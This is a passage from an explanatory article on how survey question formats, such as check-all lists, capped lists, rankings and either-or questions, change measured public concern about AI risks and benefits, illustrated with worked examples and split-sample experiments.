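# How question format changes measured beliefs about AI risks and benefits

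## The question formats and what each one counts

Much of what we know about public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from surveys. Pollsters ask which risks worry people, which benefits they expect and how they weigh the two. Readers usually see the answers as a single percentage. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when. Part of the framing is the question format, meaning the form the answer must take rather than the wording of the question. Respondents may have to tick items on a list, say yes or no, rank items or give a percentage.

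Two American polls taken about a week apart in spring 2026 had very different levels of concern about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of adults were concerned, compared with 47% in a YouGov survey (2026). Excitement was also lower in the YouGov survey, at 16% compared with 35%, so more favorable views of AI among its respondents can't alone explain the difference in concern.

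Quinnipiac's interviewers asked people by telephone how concerned they were and offered four answers. The 80% figure combines the 38% who said "very concerned" and the 42% who said "somewhat concerned". YouGov showed people ten feelings on a screen and told them to select all that applied. Someone with a mild worry could tick only "cautious", the most popular answer at 54%. If Quinnipiac had published only its "very concerned" share, its figure would have been lower than YouGov's. The samples and wording also differed, so these figures alone don't show how much of the 33-point gap is a format artifact, meaning a difference between reported figures that comes from the question format rather than from what people believe.

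### The formats

A *check-all list* shows respondents every item at once: "Which of these worry you about AI? Select all that apply," followed by job loss, misinformation, privacy and so on. *Item-by-item questions* ask for an answer on each of the same items in turn: "Does it worry you that AI may eliminate jobs, yes or no? Does it worry you that AI may spread false information, yes or no?" For both formats, pollsters normally publish the *endorsement rate*, the share of respondents who select or say yes to an item, and readers tend to take that share as the prevalence of the worry. But an empty box on a check-all list may mean either that the respondent's answer is no or that they never read the item, whereas item-by-item questions record an explicit "no".

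A *capped list* limits how many options respondents can choose, often to three. YouGov (2025) gave Americans a list of eleven possible causes of human extinction, from nuclear war to an alien invasion, and asked them to select up to three that they thought were most likely. Sixteen percent selected robots and AI. That figure excludes anyone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity but that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are even more likely to. The strictest cap allows only one choice, as in "Which of these worries you most?"

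In a *ranking*, respondents put items in order, as in "Arrange these five AI risks from most to least worrying." The result shows the order but not the distances between items, so someone very worried about all five risks and someone barely worried about any can give identical answers. Pollsters also use "rank" for capped lists, in which respondents choose a limited number of items. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, wrote that 48% of Americans "ranked" curing diseases among their top three hopes from a list of 17. That percentage is the share who chose the item, regardless of where it fell within their three.

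A *rating* question asks people to place each item separately on a scale, as in "How worried are you that AI will cause job losses: not at all, somewhat or very?" Researchers then have to decide which answers count as worried. For its questions about fears, Anthropic used a five-point scale and counted everyone who answered "somewhat worried" or above, which included every point except the lowest. A stricter cutoff would have given a lower figure from the same answers.

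*Either-or questions* offer two opposed answers. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, or more harm than good. Pew Research Center (2026) asks a softer version, whether people feel more excited than concerned or the reverse, with "equally concerned and excited" as a third answer. Such questions record which side people think is greater, but not how large they think each side is. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that when Pew had people rate risks and benefits separately, 15% rated both as high. A strict either-or question gives those people no answer that fits, and a middle answer groups them with people who see little of either.

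An *open question* gives respondents no list of answers. Researchers sort the answers into categories afterwards and then calculate the percentages. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked several thousand AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 codes, with up to three codes for each answer. Existential risk came to 3%, and "alignment and control", a separate code, came to 4%. The coders had to decide which of these two codes fit a worry about uncontrollable AI, and a different decision would have changed the published figures.

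Open questions often go to only part of the sample, so the percentages describe only the people who were asked. Pew asked adults who rated the risks of AI as high to give their main reason, and 27% of them named the erosion of human abilities and connections. Since 57% of all adults gave that rating, the 27% corresponds to about 15% of all adults.

Lastly, a *probability question* asks for a number: "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction?" The answer tells us how likely the respondent thinks the event is. Answers to "How concerned are you that AI will cause human extinction?" may differ, because a respondent can reasonably be very concerned about an outcome with a 2% chance of happening. "Concerned" could mean that the respondent thinks the event is likely or that they think it would be terrible.

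Survey researchers use "forced choice" to describe two kinds of question. One is the item-by-item question, which requires the respondent to answer every item. The other is the either-or question, which requires the respondent to pick between two opposed statements. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* uses the term both ways, contrasting it with select-all lists in one passage and with agree-disagree statements in another. A respondent can say yes to both job loss and medical progress in an item-by-item question, but can choose only one answer in an either-or question about harm and good. A claim that forced choice raises the reported level of worry is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind the researcher used.

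### One hundred people and four sets of results

Suppose 100 people each have a fixed level of concern about each of five AI risks, scored from 0 to 10. Sixty of them share one set of scores and forty share another. A pollster asks all 100 about the risks in four formats. When asked about each risk separately, people say yes to any they score at 5 or more. On a check-all list, they tick only those they score at 7 or more. When they can choose up to two risks, they choose the two they score highest, and when they can choose only one, they choose the highest.

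| Risk | Score of the 60 | Score of the 40 | Item by item | Check-all list | Cap of two | Single top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 9 | 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Privacy | 7 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Loss of control | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bias | 2 | 6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the question format cuts measured concern about loss of control from 60% to zero, even though no one has changed their mind. The top risk also changes. Misinformation and privacy tie for first in the item-by-item questions and on the check-all list, misinformation leads alone when people may pick at most two risks, and job loss leads when they may pick only one. A pollster could truthfully report that most people worry about losing control of AI or that nobody picked it, depending on the format.

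The cutoffs of 5 and 7 are assumptions. Real people don't have such exact thresholds, and experiments are needed to find out whether a list makes them stricter. The example still shows that the formats count different things. When people rate each risk separately, or use a check-all list as modelled here, the figure for a risk is the share of people whose score for that risk reaches a threshold, regardless of their scores for the other risks. When people can pick at most two risks, the figure is the share who have that risk in their top two, so it depends on everything else on the list.

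The cap affects loss of control more than any other item, because all 100 people rank it fourth and a question that allows fewer than four choices can't record it. If the pollster told everyone to choose exactly three, 40% would choose bias, the third concern of the smaller group, and still no one would choose loss of control. Yet loss of control has an average score of 5.2, compared with 3.6 for bias. Capped lists favour risks that a minority ranks near the top over risks that everyone rates as moderate.

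The choice of items matters for the same reason. If electricity costs are added to the list, and the sixty score them 10 while the forty score them 0, the other figures stay the same when each item is rated separately. But when respondents can pick at most two items, misinformation drops from 100% to 40%, and when they can pick only one, job loss drops from 60% to zero. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll that may show a similar effect. In that poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job loss. We don't know how many would have named job loss if electricity costs had not been an option.

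The hundred people's scores do not determine how they would answer an either-or question, because the scores measure only concern, and the balance of harm and good also depends on what these people hope for.

### Measuring badly and measuring something else

For some survey questions, it makes sense to ask which format gives the correct figure. In 2023, YouGov showed half of a sample a list of twelve drinks and asked them to select each one they had ever tried. The other half answered yes or no for each drink. When asked about water separately, 99% said they had tried it, but only 93% selected it from the list. Everybody has drunk water, so the check-all list undercounted by about seven percentage points.

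There is no outside record of who is worried about AI, and no agreed level at which unease becomes worry. In the example of the hundred people, every respondent answered accurately in every format. The item-by-item format counted people with at least moderate concern, the check-all format counted those with strong concern, and the capped format counted those who considered it a priority. Because these are different quantities, 60% and 0% can both be right. The mistake is to read a figure for one quantity as a figure for another.

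In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026). The same voters answered both questions, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap. The 25% in the article's title, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, are the voters who held the belief and left AI out of their top two. Their answers don't show that they don't care, because a voter may care a good deal about AI and still have two issues that matter more. Similarly, all 100 people in the example cared to some degree about loss of control, but none had room to list it.

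The two problems occur together in actual surveys. Some people leave a box empty because their concern is mild, which is a fair answer to a question about strong concern. Others leave it empty through satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer instead of working out the most accurate one. Item-by-item questions carry the opposite risk of acquiescence, a tendency to say yes whatever the statement is. An unread item or an automatic yes is an error under any definition of worry, but readers cannot separate such errors from differences in how people understood the question by looking at a published endorsement rate.

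### Separating format from sample and chance

A *split-sample experiment* is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of a format. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question, so the groups differ only by chance, and any difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the version. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, did this with 4,581 American adults, giving half of them check-all lists and half item-by-item questions. The Quinnipiac and YouGov polls differed in sample, wording and date as well as format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of format.

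*Sampling error* is the chance variation that arises because a pollster questions only some people. Pollsters usually state it as a margin at 95% confidence, meaning that about 95 of 100 such samples would give a result within that distance of the true population figure. For a result near 50% in a simple random sample, the margin in percentage points is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For Quinnipiac's 1,397 adults, that is 2.6 points. Quinnipiac's stated margin is 3.3 points because it includes the design effect, the precision lost through weighting and the way the poll draws its sample. Comparisons between groups need more people. In a split-sample experiment with 500 respondents per version, a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance.

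A large sample doesn't remove the effects of question format. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans and reports a national margin of error of 0.6 points. In that survey, 64% feared job loss and 48% chose curing diseases, but this doesn't show that fear outweighs hope, because the 64% comes from ratings and the 48% from a list where respondents could pick at most three items. Anthropic itself warns that the numbers "aren't comparable".

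Samples also differ in how people get into them. In a *probability sample*, the pollster selects people at random from a population, as Quinnipiac does by dialling random telephone numbers. In an *opt-in sample*, such as YouGov's, the respondents have volunteered for a panel, and the pollster selects and weights them to resemble the population. Online surveys can also use probability-based panels, as did the one reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The term "representative" is less informative than it sounds, because Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* that 14 of 44 papers on AI surveys claimed representative samples and used the term inconsistently.

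Question format often varies with survey method, which makes polls even harder to compare. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reported that surveys commonly used check-all lists on the web and on paper but asked a yes-or-no question about each item by telephone, on the assumption that people would answer both formats alike. Where pollsters still do this, a gap between a telephone poll and a web poll may look like a difference in opinion between two populations when it is partly an effect of question format.

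## Why the same person answers differently when the format changes

The hundred people in the earlier example had a fixed score for every risk and only had to compare it with a threshold. Real respondents rarely have such scores ready. They have to work out an answer in a few seconds, and the question format affects how they do it.

### Four steps to an answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a question into four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, combining these into a judgment and selecting a response. A respondent asked "Are you worried about AI and jobs?" first has to decide whether the question means her own job or other people's, and today's chatbots or some future system. She then remembers a news story about layoffs and a colleague who likes working with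 a chatbot. Weighing these up leaves her slightly uneasy. On a four-point scale she can report that as "somewhat concerned", but on a yes-or-no question she has to decide whether slight unease counts as worry, and on a check-all list whether it is enough to tick the box.

Format most obviously affects that last step, but it can change the earlier ones too. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) warn in *Respondents' Understanding of Survey Questions* that, at the first step, people may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. People can use the other items on a list to work out what an item means. Those other items can also make it seem redundant, so someone who has ticked "job loss" may leave "economic inequality" blank.

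When people answer a question, they recall only some of their beliefs about the subject. These tend to be the ones that come to mind most easily, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to them. A list of ten risks can remind respondents of some they might not have thought of if asked an open question. Earlier items can also set the standard for judging later ones. People are less likely to support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they have just been asked about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. Similarly, job loss may seem minor to respondents who have just been asked about human extinction.

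Neighbouring questions can strongly affect answers when people know little about the subject. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. When the researchers scattered the same inflation questions through the questionnaire, support was 8.8%. Respondents who had just been thinking about inflation apparently took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a repeat of the experiment with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was.

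### Opinions formed during the interview

Researchers disagree about how much of an opinion exists before the interview starts. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on such questions and picked an answer almost at random.

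His figure fits two very different explanations equally well. In the first, six of the twenty people have firm opinions and the other fourteen choose between the two answers at random each time. Seven of the fourteen will match their earlier answer by chance, bringing the total to thirteen. In the second, all twenty have a lasting leaning, which each expresses 77% of the time, giving the opposite answer otherwise. About thirteen will again give matching answers. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, which analysed a panel interviewed between 1956 and 1960, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people with a true attitude can still vary somewhat in their answers over time.

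Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a third view. They argued that most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, and that people answer a question by averaging the reasons that are in mind, which are more likely to include recent thoughts. In May, one teacher in their data wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

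Such mixed feelings were common. When interviewers asked people to think about a question before answering, roughly 75% showed some conflict on each of three issues, compared with 36% to 48% when people answered first and then said what had gone through their minds. In the second group, the correlation between people's reported thoughts and their answers averaged about 0.7, though Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that this doesn't prove the thoughts caused the answers.

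Suppose a woman has six reasons to think AI will do more harm than good and four to think it will do more good. Each time someone asks, three of the ten come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She will answer "more harm" 67% of the time. In two separate interviews she will give matching answers only 56% of the time, although her reasons haven't changed. Now suppose the previous question was about AI in medicine, so one of her four reasons for expecting more good is already in mind and she recalls just two more. Her chance of answering "more harm" falls to 42%.

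If this view is right, there may be no single true answer for a question format to measure, though people may still hold underlying opinions. In a later reassessment, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller kept the sampling model but thought he had overstated the importance of the survey answers it explains. He also thought he had given too little weight to opinions that political elites can't easily shape and that people may struggle to put into words when answering a survey.

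### Shortcuts

All of this assumes that respondents make some effort. Jon Krosnick's theory of satisficing describes what they do when they don't. Some people search their memory only partly and accept the first reasonable answer. Others skip the search and agree with whatever the question states, give every item the same rating or say they don't know. People are more likely to do this when a question is hard and they are tired or uninterested. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, regarded satisficing as a useful supplement to the four-step model, which had neglected motivation.

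A check-all list makes the shortcut easy, because a respondent can tick two items and move on. Smyth and colleagues reasoned that such satisficing should produce fast answers and extra ticks near the top of the list. This preference for early items is called a *primacy effect*. On the telephone, respondents tend to favor the last items instead because, as Lau and Kennedy point out, people remember best what the interviewer has just read out.

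Pollsters often randomise the order of the items so that none is always near the bottom of the list. Suppose half of respondents are worried about each item, but they fail to tick 10% of the boxes that apply to them in the top half of the list and 30% in the bottom half. In a fixed order, items in the top half would score 45% and those in the bottom half 35%. In random order, they would all score 40%. Randomising would make the comparison between items fair, but every figure would still be ten points too low.

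Item-by-item questions make it harder to skip items, but they let people say yes to everything. Some respondents may do so because "no" feels disagreeable, and others because they aren't thinking about the question. Smyth and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" answer to two of their questions. If undecided people had been saying yes out of politeness, the new answer should have drawn some of them away from "yes", but it didn't. This is evidence against polite agreement among students at one university answering questions about sports and the campus, but it doesn't rule out automatic agreement on questions about AI.

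Item-by-item questions can also raise the figures because people who think longer about an item are more likely to find reasons why it applies. When people are asked whether they have ever used a campus library, the extra thought corrects an omission. But thinking longer about whether AI surveillance worries them may either remind them of a worry they already had or create a new one.

These theories lead to different expectations for each format:

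| Format | Likely lapse | Expected effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Check-all list | Ticking a few early items and stopping | Shares too low, especially near the bottom of a list on a screen |
| Item-by-item questions | Saying yes to everything | Shares too high, especially for rare worries |
| Capped list | Taking the first acceptable items | Extra choices for early items, on top of the limit the cap sets |
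| Ranking | Ordering the middle and lower items carelessly | More noise in the lower places than at the top |
| Rating | Giving every item the same score | Items look more alike than they are |
| Either-or question | Going with the first reason that comes to mind | Answers shift with the preceding questions |
| Open question | Naming something recently in the news | Low shares for most items, higher ones for topical items |
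| Probability question | Saying 50% to mean "no idea" | Too many answers at 50%, which raises the average for unlikely events |

### Why AI should be more sensitive to format

Respondents have trouble with questions about AI at each of the four steps. Tahaei and colleagues acknowledge that the term's "meaning and scope remain in flux", so two people who both say they are worried about AI may have different things in mind. A person who hasn't thought much about an item such as "loss of control" has little to retrieve and has to take cues from the rest of the questionnaire, as respondents did with the Monetary Control Bill. Someone who has thought about it may have many reasons on both sides to weigh. The last step is hard even for a person with a clear judgment, because people don't agree on how much unease counts as worry.

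Converse found that answers became less stable as questions moved away from everyday life. Over two years, views on guaranteed employment were more stable than views on foreign aid. If answers about AI follow the same pattern, those about job loss should be more stable than those about AI systems escaping human control. Lau and Kennedy also cite earlier survey research which found that question format affects vague attitudes more than concrete behaviour.

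These effects may not fade as people get used to AI. Zaller and Feldman cite research showing that seemingly irrelevant features of a survey influence sophisticated respondents as well as unsophisticated ones. In their own data, politically aware people generally had more reasons to draw on, but these can include more reasons on both sides. Using a chatbot every day might settle what a person understands by "AI" but leave them just as torn about whether it does more good than harm. Making the question more specific seems more promising, because clearer wording removed the context effect in Tourangeau and Rasinski's repeat experiment. "Are you worried that an employer might use AI to reject your job application?" leaves much less to interpret than "Are you worried about AI and jobs?"

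### Missed boxes and automatic yeses

Simple formulas show how large these errors would have to be to explain a given gap between formats. Let *p* be the share of people who are truly worried about an item. On a check-all list, suppose worried people fail to tick the box in a share *m* of cases:

check-all share = *p* × (1 − *m*)

For item-by-item questions, suppose all the worried people say yes, and so does a share *a* of those who should say no:

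item-by-item share = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Now suppose a split-sample experiment finds 40% with the list and 50% with the separate question. Any true share from 40% to 50% can produce that result:

| True share worried | Boxes missed on the list (*m*) | False yeses to the separate question (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 45% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 0% | 16.7% |

The separate question is exactly right in the first row, and the list is exactly right in the last. The experiment gives two results, but there are three unknowns, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell which format is more accurate. Averaging the two results amounts to assuming one of the possibilities.

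Outside knowledge can show which format gives the more accurate figure. YouGov's check-all figure for water could be right only if 7% of the sample had never drunk any and about 86% of those people falsely said they had when asked separately. Lau and Kennedy had no record of their respondents' lives, so they asked about unwelcome events, such as losing a home to foreclosure. People are more likely to hide such events than to invent them, which made the higher figure more believable. It is harder to tell which figure is more accurate for worry about AI, because a person could plausibly understate or overstate it.

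Comparing many items can also help explain why the formats give different results. If people miss boxes they should have ticked, the gap between formats, in percentage points, should be largest for common worries, because more people have a box to miss. The gap should instead be largest for rare worries if people say yes automatically, since more people don't have the worry and could wrongly say yes.

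| True share worried | Gap if people miss 20% of boxes | Gap if 16.7% of the unworried say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 15 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 8.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 3.3 points |

This test works only if each kind of error occurs at about the same rate for every item, which may not be true. For example, people probably miss boxes more often for mild worries than for strong ones. If each error's rate is about the same across items, neither error changes the order of the items, so a pollster could still learn which worry is most common without knowing how common it is.

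The errors distort results more when a pollster uses one format for risks and the other for benefits. Suppose 40% of people fear a certain risk and 40% expect a certain benefit. With the error rates above, separate questions would show 50% fearing the risk, and a check-all list would show 32% expecting the benefit. The poll would report an 18-point gap between two beliefs that are equally common.

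Both formulas assume that *p* is the same in both formats, but Zaller and Feldman's theory gives reason to doubt this. For example, 40% of people might feel worried when they look over a list, and 50% might feel worried after thinking briefly about the item on its own. The figures would then differ even if nobody missed a box or said yes automatically, and each would correctly describe what people felt when they answered. To choose between the figures, we would need to decide which state of mind we want to measure.

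### The arithmetic of capped lists

A cap on how many items people can choose lowers the figures even when everyone answers carefully. If a list has *J* items and each person may choose at most *k*, the shares for all the items add up to at most *k* × 100%, so the average share can't exceed *k*/*J*. With three choices from 16 items, that limit is 18.75%. If respondents worried about eight of the 16 on average, separate questions would give an average of 50%, and the capped list would miss at least five of every eight worries.

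The limit applies to the average, so one popular item can still score far above it, but only if others fall below. Adding items lowers the limit, from 37.5% for three choices from eight items to 15% for three choices from twenty. A worry can therefore lose support between two polls just because the second poll had a longer list.

In Anthropic's capped question from the previous section, 48% chose curing diseases, nearly three times the highest possible average for the items on its list of hopes (17.6%). In YouGov's, 16% chose robots and AI, well below the highest possible average for its list of causes of extinction (27.3%). Comparing a result with this average gives a better sense of scale than the raw percentage, but it doesn't make the two polls comparable, because each item's share still depends on the other items on the list.

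The way a pollster divides a topic into answer options can also change which worry ranks first. Suppose people may choose only one worry, and 30% choose misinformation while 20% choose job loss. If the pollster replaces misinformation with "fake videos" and "false news stories", and the people who chose it split evenly between them, each gets 15% and job loss ranks first.

### Random answers

Some respondents click without reading. If someone picks *k* of *J* items at random, each item has a *k*/*J* chance of being among them. Let *q* be the share of respondents who do this, and let *p* be the share of careful respondents who choose the item:

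published share = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *k*/*J*

Suppose 20% of a poll's respondents answer at random, and 5% of the careful remainder choose human extinction as one of their three main worries from a list of ten. Each random respondent has a 30% chance of choosing extinction, so they add 6 percentage points to the published figure, while the careful respondents add 4. The published figure is then 10%, twice the share among careful respondents, and most of the people who chose extinction never read the item.

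Random answers pull every item towards *k*/*J*, which is 30% here. An item with a true share of 30% stays at 30%, and one with a true share of 60% drops to 54%. The relative error is largest for rare beliefs. Blair, Chou and Imai (2019), in *List Experiments with Measurement Error*, make a similar point about a method in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them. Errors from inattention can mislead researchers who use this method, especially when they are studying a rare trait.

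The size of the distortion depends on the format, because a random click is likelier to count as worry in some formats than in others. With the same 5% true share and the same 20% of random respondents, the results would be:

| Question | Chance that a random answer counts as worry | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of ten | 10% | 6% |
| Choose three of ten | 30% | 10% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 14% |
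| Five-point scale, counting all but the lowest point | 80% | 20% |

The last row uses the same cutoff as Anthropic's questions about fears. That cutoff would count most random answers as worried, but the row doesn't show that many of Anthropic's respondents answered at random. On a check-all list, the chance that a careless respondent ticks a given box isn't fixed, because it depends on how many boxes they decide to tick. If careless respondents tick none, the published share falls to 4%.

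Researchers can undo the distortion if they know *q*, the share of people who answered at random. They subtract *q* × *k*/*J* from the published share and divide by 1 − *q*, which turns the 10% back into 5%. They can estimate *q* by including a control statement with a known answer. A random yes or no will be wrong half the time, so if 10% of people get it wrong, about 20% were probably answering at random. For rankings, Atsusaka and Kim estimate *q* with an extra ranking question that has a known correct order.

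These estimates also contain errors. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering (2024)* describes a survey in which some people looked careless because they got the control statement wrong, when in fact they didn't know whether they were accredited or licensed. The survey also used very fast completion times to identify random answers, but some respondents failed to stop the timer. When a belief is rare, small errors in *q* can greatly change the corrected share. In the extinction example, an estimate of 15% random respondents would give a corrected share of 6.5%, and 25% would give 3.3%. If a third of the sample had answered at random, their answers would account for the whole 10%.

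## Experiments comparing check-all lists with item-by-item questions

In 2002 and 2003, Smyth and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at Washington State University three times, twice on the web and once on paper. Each survey drew more than 1,000 responses. They randomly gave students different versions of the questionnaire. Where one version had a check-all list, another required an answer, such as yes or no, for every item on the same list. The lists had between 9 and 15 items. Some covered facts, such as which campus food vendors students used, and others covered opinions, such as how the university should adjust its budget.

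Students chose an average of 4.1 items per question from the check-all lists and 5.0 when they answered item by item. The item-by-item average was higher in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. Dividing each difference by the length of its list gives an average gap of about 7 percentage points per item. The gap was about 2 points when students reported their possessions and about 18 points when they chose descriptions that fit their campus.

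On the web, students took two and a half times as long on average to answer the item-by-item questions as the check-all lists. They spent part of the extra time clicking "no", but Smyth and colleagues argued that they were also thinking harder. On the check-all lists, students who took longer than average ticked an average of 5.6 items, and the rest ticked 3.7. Among those who answered item by item, slower and faster students said yes to about the same number of items (5.2 and 5.0). The faster check-all students also favoured items near the top of the list in eight of ten tests, whereas the slower ones did so in only one.

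The link between time and ticks is weaker evidence of skimming than it looks, because students with more items to tick will take longer however carefully they read. Students who answer item by item all click the same number of times, so the link should disappear for them whether or not they think harder. The slow check-all students also chose more items than the item-by-item group, which suggests they had more to report. The preference for early items is better evidence of skimming, because a student's true answer doesn't depend on where an item appears.

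*Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) repeated the analysis on a random sample of British adults and found neither pattern. People who spent longer than average on a check-all list of eight ways to reduce poverty ticked 3.7 of them on average, while people who answered item by item said yes to 5.3. The faster check-all respondents showed no clear preference for the top half of the list. The gap between the formats was larger than among the American students, but hurried reading didn't seem to explain it.

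### Web lists and telephone questions

Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) randomly assigned students to a web or telephone survey to find out what happens when pollsters use check-all lists on the web but yes-or-no questions on the telephone. Students chose 37.2% of the items from check-all lists on the web and said yes to 41.3% of the same items on the telephone. When both groups answered yes or no, on a somewhat different set of questions, the figures were 50.8% on the web and 51.2% on the telephone. The difference in the first comparison therefore came almost entirely from the question format.

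Outside a university, using the same question format by telephone and on the web may not be enough to get matching answers. Nicolaas and colleagues found that British adults said yes to an average of 5.6 of eight ways to reduce poverty by telephone and 5.1 on the web, although both groups answered item by item.

### The size of the gap for facts and events

Thomas and Klein (2006), in *Merely Incidental?*, ran five web experiments with members of a commercial survey panel. They asked about everyday facts, such as whether people had joined a protest against a company, what they had bought at a convenience store and which kitchen appliances they owned. Across 182 comparisons, an average of 44.5% of respondents endorsed an item on a check-all list, compared with 51.7% when it was a yes-or-no question. In one experiment with 25,800 people in eight countries, the gap appeared in every country,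 from about 4 percentage points in Australia to almost 12 in Italy. *Effect of question formats on item endorsement rates in Web surveys* (Erikawa and Yamada, 2015), a survey of 1,559 adults in the Tokyo area, also found that people chose fewer items and answered faster with a check-all list.

Longer check-all lists made the loss worse. In the convenience-store experiment, people who saw only five products on a check-all list ticked an average of 2.28 of them. When the list also contained 5, 10 or 15 other products, they ticked an average of 2.04 of the original five. Adding the other products thus lowered the share of people ticking each original product by an average of about 5 percentage points. Among people who answered yes or no for each product, the averages were 2.55 and 2.46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

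*Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* (Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues, 2015), a review of the research, reports that items are endorsed 1.42 times as often, on average, when asked about separately as when presented in a check-all list. At that rate, an item that 30% of people tick on a list would get about 43% when asked about separately. The factor can't apply to every item, since it would raise 75% to more than 100%.

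In their 2018 experiment, Lau and Kennedy asked members of Pew's online panel which of six misfortunes had happened to them and, later in the survey, which of six others had happened to them or someone in their immediate family. Half of the 4,581 respondents saw both questions as check-all lists, each ending with a "none of these" box. The other half answered separately about each event, choosing between "Yes, has happened to me" and "No, has not happened to me". For the second set of events, both answers ended with "or my family".

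All twelve events had higher figures when people answered about each one separately. Lau and Kennedy put the average gap at 8 points, although the rounded figures for the twelve events give about 7. The table shows six of the events. Its figures for bribes come from a later review by MeasuringU, a company that studies how people use websites and other products.

| Event | Check-all list | Item by item | Gap |
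|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman | 36% | 52% | 16 points |
| Lost a job and struggled to find another (self or family) | 51% | 63% | 12 points |
| Filed for bankruptcy (self or family) | 27% | 37% | 10 points |
| Denied coverage by a health insurer | 13% | 19% | 6 points |
| Treated for alcohol or drug addiction (self or family) | 28% | 32% | 4 points |
| Asked to pay a bribe | 4% | 6% | 2 points |

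In this experiment, the order of items had about the same effect in both formats. The first family event that people saw scored 6.6 points higher than the last on the check-all list and 6.4 points higher in the separate questions. For the personal events, the differences were 2.6 and 2.2 points. If people had simply ticked a few early boxes and stopped, early items would have had a much larger advantage on the check-all list than in the separate questions. The similar differences suggest that whatever made people leave boxes empty affected the whole list.

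### What happens to the order

The six personal events ranked in the same order in both formats. Among the six family events, only bankruptcy and addiction treatment swapped places, and they were just one point apart on the check-all list. Callegaro and colleagues also concluded that the order stays the same. In Thomas and Klein's experiments, the two formats' figures had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

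A correlation that high is easier to reach when the items differ widely in how many people select them. Thomas and Klein's items ranged from fresh produce bought at a convenience store, which about 1% selected in one of the lists, to irons, which 99% of British respondents said they owned. No plausible format effect could reverse the order of those two. Worries about AI may be only a few points apart, and the experiments are much weaker evidence that the order of such close items would stay the same across formats.

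### Grids and separate questions

A pollster can ask item-by-item questions one after another or put them in a *grid*, with each item in a row beside yes and no buttons. Some researchers think grids remove most of the gap with check-all lists. In an experiment by MeasuringU, 201 people answered one question about well-known shopping websites as a check-all list and another as a grid. They selected 54.06% of the sites on the lists and 54.11% in the grids, but the sample was so small that the true gap could be more than 4 points in either direction. In another survey, 260 people selected 55.4% of the sites on check-all lists and 58.5% in separate yes-or-no questions, a difference that could also be due to chance.

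The journal version of this work, Lewis and Sauro's *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* (2021), put the gap in Smyth and colleagues' 2006 experiments at 0.7 points. Lewis and Sauro mistakenly divided the average number of items that students chose in one question by 128, the total number of items in all the questions. By that method, a student who chose every item in a 15-item question would score only about 12%. Dividing by the number of items in each question gives the gap of about 7 points reported above.

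Other experiments found gaps even with grids. Thomas and Klein used grids throughout, and their average gap was 7.2 points. The 2008 experiment by Smyth and colleagues also used grids on the web, according to MeasuringU. Students in that experiment chose 38.3% of items on check-all lists and 42.3% when they answered yes or no. A grid may still produce a smaller gap than separate questions, but MeasuringU tested the two in different surveys, so its results aren't enough to tell.

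Respondents prefer check-all lists. In MeasuringU's surveys, 72% preferred them to grids, while 13% preferred grids. When the alternative was separate questions, 62% preferred check-all lists and 17% preferred separate questions. Switching to item-by-item questions therefore risks annoying respondents, and some may abandon the survey.

### Larger gaps for attitudes

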